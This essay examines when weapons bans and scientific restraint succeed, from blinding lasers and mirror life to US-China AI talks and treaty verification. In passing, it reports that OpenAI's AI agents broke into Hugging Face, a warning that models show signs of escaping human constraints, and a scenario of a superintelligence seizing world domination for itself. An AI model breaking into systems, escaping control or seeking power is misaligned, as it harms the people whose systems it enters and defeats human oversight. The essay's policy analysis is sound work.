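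Sweden raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and from 1989 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held meetings of doctors, lawyers and weapons experts. Several governments replied that if an army may kill a soldier, it may also blind one. Scharre and Lamberth agree that it is not obvious why blinding is worse. But the image of young men blinded for life was easy to understand, and in 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes. That September the US defence secretary, William Perry, ruled out the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The US Army cancelled its rifle laser the same autumn, and in October states adopted a ban on such weapons as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

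The protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It allows range-finders, lasers that attack optical equipment, and "dazzlers" that temporarily blind people, even if some of these accidentally cause permanent injuries. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrow scope explains much of the protocol's success, because armies can still stop an enemy from aiming. The United States also had many pilots who would have been at risk if cheap blinding lasers had spread.

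No country has made such lasers standard equipment, although many could. We can't know how many would have done so without the protocol. But a government had spent money on a weapon, its army wanted it, and a competitor was selling one, and we would normally expect an arms race in those conditions.

### Bombs from balloons

The Hague conference of 1899 banned launching explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had asked for the time limit. He accepted that balloons of the day could not hit their targets, but thought better aircraft might one day bomb accurately enough to shorten wars.

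By the time the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships could steer and the Wright brothers had flown. Britain and the United States accepted the renewal, but Germany, France and Russia did not. A German airship bombed Liège in August 1914, killing nine civilians, and air raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people during the war. Scharre and Lamberth reasonably count this as a failure of the Hague rules, but Germany had never accepted the renewed ban. The norm had therefore mostly collapsed seven years before the war, once bombing looked useful.

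The same conference also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas and bullets that expand in the body. In 1915 Germany evaded the ban on gas shells by releasing chlorine from cylinders. The ban on expanding bullets has largely held, and armies that comply with it can use ordinary bullets instead.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. They can keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, react faster than people, and fight without endangering their own side's soldiers. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, worries most about scale. If each weapon no longer needs an operator, a state could send huge coordinated swarms, which might eventually kill as many people as weapons of mass destruction. Autonomous weapons might also behave unpredictably when they meet an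 enemy's systems, and victims might not know who sent the weapons.

Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had produced the ban on blinding lasers. Trager writes that by the end of 2021, governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty.

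The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries supported a binding agreement and only about a dozen opposed one, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published during the talks, urged states to act now to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. US and Russian opposition had already cast doubt on the expert talks in September (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

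At UN talks on AI killer robots, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

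Any one of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can block a decision. This can't fully explain why the convention hasn't banned autonomous weapons, because it banned blinding lasers under the same rule. The larger difference is that militaries giving up blinding lasers could still use dazzlers, which impair vision only temporarily, while autonomous weapons have no comparable substitute. A drone with a human pilot can replace an autonomous one only until its control link is jammed.

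It is also less clear which autonomous weapons a ban should cover. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades, and few people want to ban those. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and any that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. People could easily disagree about which weapons fall into the second group. A drone may look the same whether or not its software can choose targets, which is why Scharre and Lamberth suggested that states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones. That was reasonable in 2022, but Russia and Ukraine have since made such drones central to how they fight.

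The norm has 130 supporters, far more than the roughly one-third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a cascade, but it lacks the states that matter most. The supporters could write a treaty without them, as happened with landmines. Only 14 countries backed a landmine ban at the CCW in 1995, but two years later 122 signed one outside it, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still make them disreputable, and perhaps slow their spread.

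Trager's alternative would let a few powerful states keep the advanced systems if they stop others from getting them, with security guarantees for countries that go without. The major powers would find this easier to accept, but it would do nothing to prevent a war between them. Software is also easy to copy, which would make it hard to stop the systems from spreading.

Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale. A preventive norm is therefore still barely possible, but it may be too late by 2028.

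### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists have sometimes restrained themselves without waiting for governments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread.

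In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on the risk. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits, but others could go ahead in sealed laboratories or with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them from 1979, as the danger came to seem smaller.

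The pause was short and affected a small field whose members mostly knew each other. Anyone who ignored it risked losing public funding. The scientists promised to wait for rules, not to give up the research. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Around then, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering and violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The pause is therefore good evidence that scientists in open laboratories can restrain each other, but it isn't evidence about military laboratories.

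### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of ordinary life. Such bacteria might evade immune systems, as well as the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists said nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support the work. Some of the 38 had been trying to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

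One doubt is whether mirror bacteria could find enough to eat, since most food around them would have the wrong handedness. The scientists answered that some bacteria can live on nutrients without handedness, such as glycerol, and that someone could engineer a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary sugars.

The international scientific community has received the warning well. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that researchers discussed mirror life at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, but reports that preventing it is proving harder than that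 agreement suggests.

Part of the difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Mirror molecules could make useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. The obvious way to produce them cheaply is to build a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins, but this would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. A ban on living mirror organisms would be a very clear rule, but it might matter more to limit how close researchers may come to making one, and that limit would be much less clear.

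Governments have moved more slowly. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, Glickstein (2026) explains the basic science to officials who may be new to the subject and describes policy discussions as still emerging. Glickstein says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so restraint would have to last far longer than the 1974 pause. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reports that it may now be possible to detect mirror organisms, which could help enforce a ban.

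### What the successes have in common

The condition the cases support best is low military value, meaning that a weapon adds little to what a state already has. Lasers that blind people would have been useful, but not much more useful than lasers that dazzle them. The value also has to stay low, as the balloon ban shows.

A clear line also helps a norm form. Scharre and Lamberth cite Schelling's point that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises many questions. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany hardly used gas in battle. Both also tried at first to bomb only military targets, but they abandoned that limit after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules about a weapon's purpose, since nobody can predict the technical details. The laser protocol has such a rule. However,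 a government can lie about a weapon's purpose more easily than about its size or range.

A norm is also more likely to hold if few actors could break it. If five laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within 30 years would be about 14 per cent. With fifty laboratories, it would be about 78 per cent.

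Visible horror seems to matter less. It helped with lasers, but there were no victims to show in Antarctica, and years of publicity about killer robots have not changed the positions of the main military powers. Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who lists public opinion among eight influences on weapons bans but calls it "far from decisive".

Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether states want a ban depends on the weapon's military value and its "horribleness", which includes threats to stability as well as suffering. They say a ban's feasibility depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many have to agree. They add that one ban makes a similar one easier, as old taboos on poison did for the ban on gas. Most of this fits the cases here. The main exception is checking compliance, since the Antarctic Treaty has open inspections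 and the laser protocol has none, yet both have held. Trager's explanation for chemical and biological weapons, that powerful states cared less about monitoring because they thought they had better weapons, probably applies here too.

The list is about states, so it leaves out who gives the warning, which mattered in biology. Both warnings came from people who could have done the work themselves and would have gained from it, so they were hard to dismiss as ignorant or hostile to science.

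### Did anyone want these weapons?

There is a lot of truth in the sceptical view that states only ban weapons nobody wants. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, and the 1967 and 1971 treaties ruled out options that were already inferior to the superpowers' missiles and submarines.

Militaries did want some of the things these bans prohibited. The US Army wanted its rifle laser, and in 1959 it had also drawn up plans for a military outpost on the Moon. Gas had some value too, since soldiers fight badly in masks. A ban can also keep demand from growing, because without a programme there are no manufacturers or officers to lobby for the weapon. The objection does hold for any weapon that promises a decisive advantage, and none of the successful bans discussed here covered such a weapon.

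A ban on a weapon that seems useless can become valuable later. Few of the states that signed the Outer Space Treaty thought they were giving up much by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but the treaty is now the main legal obstacle to deploying one that could wreck the satellites everyone relies on.

### Does it take a disaster?

Restraint came before any serious harm in the cases of Antarctica, the seabed, blinding lasers and recombinant DNA, which counts against another common view, that governments act only after a catastrophe. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governance tends to follow the perception of an extreme risk, and that fear of a future danger can prompt action just as a past one can. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people agree more easily on the evils to avoid than on the good to aim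 for.

The fear usually came from real events, though. Hiroshima made people afraid of nuclear weapons wherever anyone put them, and the poison gas of the First World War had left blinded soldiers in many European towns. Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them.

A disaster does not always produce a ban, because people who have seen a weapon work may want one of their own. German raids on London in the First World War terrified the British, but their air force concluded that bombing could break a nation's will and built a fleet of long-range bombers. Rules on air warfare drafted in 1923 never came into force.

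Governments are unlikely to be able to learn from a small disaster with mirror bacteria, because a strain that escaped and spread might be impossible to eradicate. Scientists who want a ban can present laboratory results on mirror molecules and arguments about immune systems, but they can't safely run the experiment that would show how dangerous the bacteria are.

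## Is a norm against dangerous AI development forming?

AI is a harder case than mirror life, because the companies that could build a dangerous system are competing to build more capable ones, and their governments want them to stay ahead. Governments, scientists and companies have still made many statements since 2023 about keeping AI under human control. These statements mix up three possible norms, and a government can sincerely support the first two in the table below while still wanting to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) as fast as it can.

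| Norm | Who has endorsed it | In what words | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control of weapons | The US and China on nuclear weapons (2024) and, by the American account, on major military operations (2026) | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promises only |
| States warn each other of AI incidents | The US and China (2026) | "establish a bilateral communication channel" | To set up the channel, but not to use it in any particular case |
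| Nobody builds AI beyond human control | Many scientists and some company leaders; Britain and China in general terms | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" | None |

### Humans in charge of weapons

The norm of human control is most developed for nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States committed to it in 2022. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The promise was easy to make because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

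In November 2026 the two countries seemed to go further. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI). But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying in the same interview that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

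These rules are different. A ban on leaving any military decision to AI would rule out most autonomous weapons. A rule that covered only the launch of major operations would allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets if a person had ordered the attack. Even the Soviet Dead Hand system would have complied with this second rule, because an official in a bunker made the final decision.

The Chinese account was vaguer. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), it said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement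 would work.

For other weapons, many countries support the norm, but not those whose support matters most. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) describes how the Netherlands and South Korea have led consultations that produced declarations in favour of human control. China did not endorse the one agreed in Seoul in 2024. In Geneva, the United States opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in the same week that Bessent praised the agreement with Xi.

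### Warning each other of incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. This time the two governments published almost the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the main difference is that the American one calls the technology SI while the Chinese one calls it AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

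Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Older agreements were more specific than the 2026 texts. A 1971 agreement obliges Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A 1986 convention, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could endanger another country. Under the 2026 texts, it's hard to say, for example, whether the United States should have told China when OpenAI's AI agents broke into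 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

Even with a clear definition, a government will be tempted to keep quiet about its most serious accidents, because reporting them also reveals what its systems can do. The other side may also not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

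Still, the channel is a real step, because the two states that matter most have agreed to it in writing. The hotline of 1963 was similarly modest, and the superpowers agreed to their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later. But the White House does not want the talks to lead to limits on AI. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

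### Building only what humans can control

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, and said that many of the risks were "best addressed through international cooperation". The signatories agreed to study the risks and keep meeting, but did not promise to refrain from building anything.

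The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, as well as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They are an unusually varied group of norm entrepreneurs, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Researchers have also drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, but no government has adopted it.

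Governments prefer a looser phrase. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that China and the United States could "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". A day earlier, Bengio had told the UN Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, says Xi's words almost exactly echoed Bengio's, but the word "demonstrably" makes a large difference. Bengio's version would require developers to show that they could control a system, whereas any government that expects to control what it builds can accept Xi's version and continue development as before.

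Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative an outlet. The essay does not set policy, but the journal is written mainly for party members, so it is probably better evidence of what officials believe than a speech to foreigners would be. It might therefore make an American government somewhat more confident that China would also hold back, which matters a great deal in a stag hunt.

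### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to "draw a line in the sand" over human control. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
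- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces the passage he read to MPs. It says that companies are using AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up development. The letter calls it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without humans. Burnham called that prospect a dangerous tipping point.

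The second and third guardrails could become real obligations, since a government can check whether a company has reported an incident or let inspectors in. The first describes a result without saying what a developer must do, or stop doing, if it can't achieve that result. Draft standards, which the institute plans to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December, may fill some of that gap. But G20 agreements are not binding, and the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI.

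### Would companies accept limits?

On the day of Burnham's speech, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

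Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model predicts a text of N words one word at a time and gives the correct words probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of each word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. A limit would presumably bar models from going below a set perplexity until their developers had proved the safeguards.

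Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This training can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it much better at predicting text. Kaplan's objection seems right, but it concerns which measure to use, and two competitors are now publicly discussing how to measure a limit.

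The companies have an interest in the outcome. At the Security Council in September, Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked governments for shared rules. Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to check each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Roytburg notes that extensive testing and verification would suit a few rich companies best. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off OpenAI's agents, so the team used an open Chinese model. He thinks control of AI by a few companies and countries is more dangerous than powerful AI itself.

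Pakistan warned the council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. Many developing countries could therefore see a norm against dangerous AI as a way to hold them back, much as some see the rules against nuclear proliferation.

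### The race continues

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. In July he said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Before meeting Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A week after the two governments announced the incident channel, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Instead, he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

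In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including rented chips in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

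Trump's statements may be partly for show, since his Treasury secretary proposed the incident channel, but China can't be sure of that. China's statements are more cautious, but it is also building up its chip industry. Neither government has stopped its companies from developing more powerful systems.

### How AI compares with earlier bans

Low military value best explains earlier bans, and AI's military value is high. Unlike blinding lasers, AI that can find targets or break into networks has no obvious substitute. The same models also write software and help to develop medicines, so a broad ban would require states to give up far more than a weapon. A ban on ASI alone would let states keep weaker systems and much of AI's economic value, but a government that expects ASI to decide every later contest would still find it hard to accept.

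There is also no clear line between acceptable and dangerous AI development. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so they have no separate word for what a ban would cover. Companies also improve their models gradually, so a model may cross a dangerous threshold without anyone noticing.

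A third difficulty is that the United States thinks it is winning, so it has less reason to want a ban. Bessent says China's chipmakers are probably "many years behind".

In other respects AI is a better candidate. Nobody has built ASI, so no army depends on it, and only a few companies, mostly in two countries, are close to being able to try. As in biology, some of the strongest warnings come from people who could build the technology. Those warnings are less convincing than the ones about mirror life, though, because Kate Adamala gave up her project and the AI companies have not given up theirs.

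A norm against dangerous AI development also has an advantage that most of the earlier cases lacked, because a system beyond human control would endanger the country that built it. GCSP's director, Thomas Greminger, argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate, and supports a light "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk" with common definitions and minimum safeguards. It may well be enough for that, but getting rivals to stop dangerous development would also require each to believe that the other was afraid, and Trump's statements make that difficult.

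A norm against leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI therefore seems to be taking hold, and one on reporting incidents may follow if the two governments define an incident. The norm against building uncontrollable systems is still at the emergence stage. Many people are arguing for it, but no major power has accepted a limit on its own development. A major power stopping a leading company from training a more powerful system would be much better evidence of a norm than another declaration.

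### A peace treaty before superintelligence?

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), John Draper and Elias Carayannis argue that it would be catastrophically dangerous for artificial superintelligence (ASI) to emerge in a world where war is still normal. A state might use ASI to fight for world domination, or the ASI might fight for domination for itself. They therefore propose a universal treaty that would end existing wars and ban new ones, alongside a convention on cyberweapons and AI.

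The proposal has the advantage that states would not need to define ASI or agree on when it will arrive. It also addresses one of the main reasons for racing, the fear of what a rival would do after winning.

The UN Charter already bans the use of force between states. It bound Russia when it invaded Ukraine and the United States when it went to war with Iran in 2026. Governments that use force usually call it self-defence, which the Charter allows. A new treaty would have to keep that exception because hardly any state would sign without it, so it would leave the same loophole.

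The treaty would also be weakest when it was most needed, because it would not solve Fearon's commitment problem. If a state were about to build ASI, its rivals would still have reason to attack early, even if all of them had signed the treaty.

Peace could still make restraint on AI easier. Russia and Ukraine are improving their drones quickly because they are fighting each other, and governments at war will rarely give up a useful weapon. A lasting ceasefire would remove some of that pressure, even if some states had not signed a treaty.

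## How do states check that a weapons treaty is being kept?

Weapons treaties often include a way to check that states are keeping them, unlike nearly all the promises governments have made about AI. Under the stronger treaties, each state declares what it has, the others compare this with what satellites and inspectors find, and someone decides whether a mismatch is cheating and what to do about it. North Korea's case went through every stage within a year.

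### From declaration to response

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers has to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear plants. In May 1992 North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of sites and material. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single run in 1990. Inspectors can compare what they find with a declaration like this, and a mismatch may show that the state is cheating.

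Inspectors in North Korea wiped surfaces in the plant and took samples of its waste. Part of any separated plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium, so a laboratory can tell when the plutonium was separated. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. American satellites had meanwhile photographed two sites missing from the country's declaration, which looked like stores for the extra waste. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, classes satellites and spying as unilateral methods, which need no help from the state under scrutiny, and inspections as cooperative ones.

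Nobody outside North Korea knew whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb or two. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect the two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. Inspectors had exposed the lie more than thirteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, but they can't make anyone act on what they find.

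Evidence of a violation is often weak. If each visit to an innocent site has a 1 per cent chance of turning up something that looks like a violation, a hundred visits will produce at least one false alarm about 63 per cent of the time. Many treaties therefore set up a committee where a state can explain an odd finding before anyone accuses it in public.

Some critics think governments are too cautious about accusing others of violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States usually avoids calling out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. One exception began in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Reagan administration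 complained about it for years, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted it broke the treaty.

### Which violations matter

Verification can work without catching every breach. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate that verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter between two states allowed to deploy 1,550 each, but they would be a very serious violation if everyone had agreed to have none.

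The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need to make a first bomb, allowing for waste. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a bomb in weeks. The target is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, because a state would have to extract it first.

### How many sites to inspect

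Inspectors can rarely go everywhere. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and hides a banned missile at one of them. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Five such rounds, each with a new random choice of sites, raise the chance to about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If the state hides missiles at five sites, the chance of finding at least one is about 68 per cent in one round and over 99 per cent in five. Random visits are therefore much better at catching large violations than small ones, which suits Nitze's standard.

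A state determined to cheat can reduce the chance of being caught. With enough warning, it can move the missile before the inspectors arrive. If it disguises the missile so well that inspectors at the right site recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding it in five rounds falls from 67 to 41 per cent. It can also hide the missile at an undeclared site, where inspectors who visit only the 100 declared sites will never find it. Syria declared 27 chemical weapons sites after joining the ban on such weapons in 2013. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors suspected there were more than 100.

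Inspectors can also improve on a random search. If a defector or a satellite image narrows the search to 40 sites, 20 visits have a 50 per cent chance of finding a single missile, and five such rounds have a 97 per cent chance. Negotiators therefore argue at length about how much notice inspectors must give and whether they can visit undeclared sites.

### What the main treaties count

| Treaty | What it checks | How intrusive is it? | Main gap |
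|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1987 | That no medium-range missiles remain | Very: visits to bases and a constant watch at one factory on each side | Inspections ended in 2001 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Very, but only at declared bases | Warheads in storage and on short-range weapons |
| Nuclear safeguards | Plutonium and uranium | Fairly: visits, seals and cameras | Secret plants |
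| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Stockpiles and certain industrial chemicals | Very for stockpiles, less for industry | Undeclared stocks |
| Test ban, 1996 | Nuclear explosions | Hardly: sensors around the world | Very small or muffled tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nothing routinely | Not at all | Nearly everything |

A total ban is often easier to check than a limit, because a single banned object proves a violation. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all 2,692 of their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But the Votkinsk factory in the Urals kept making a permitted long-range missile that looked a lot like a banned one, so American inspectors lived next to the factory and checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

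New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side a large arsenal, so inspectors had to count weapons. Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers, identified by number. The governments also reported changes as they happened, sending more than 25,000 notifications in twelve years. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists. Before they counted a missile's warheads, the hosts covered the warheads to hide their design.

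Nuclear safeguards cover material rather than weapons, and inspectors work somewhat like auditors. Before 1991 they mostly went where states had declared material. Iraq did secret weapons work at Tuwaitha, a site they regularly visited, in buildings other than the ones they inspected. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples, but each state can choose whether to accept it.

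Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention watched members destroy all their declared stockpiles, some 72,000 tonnes, by 2023. They also visit chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the governing council can stop it. No member has demanded one, perhaps because a fruitless search would embarrass the member that asked.

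The test ban relies mainly on a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. Instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground, sea and air can detect an explosion, but only radioactive particles or gas can prove that it was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was weaker than 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Seismic stations recorded it within minutes, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. The treaty would also allow inspections on the ground once it enters into force, but the United States, China and other states must ratify it first.

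### The transparency-security trade-off

States spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces in 2016, mostly without any agreed limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is inspection itself, which can keep states from agreeing to a treaty that would leave both sides better off. As with the Baruch Plan, a visit that shows whether a state is complying may also show its rival what to attack. The inspected state then has to worry that its rival will use the information instead of keeping the agreement.

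In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the cheat would be if it armed than if it were caught and punished, and let S be the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can hold only if

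(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If an attempt to arm has a 10 per cent chance of success, the other state needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, it needs about an 88 per cent chance of detection. If inspectors can reach only 50 per cent before their visits reveal enough to make an attack tempting, the two states could agree to limit the slower weapon, which requires 33 per cent, but not the faster one, which requires 88 per cent.

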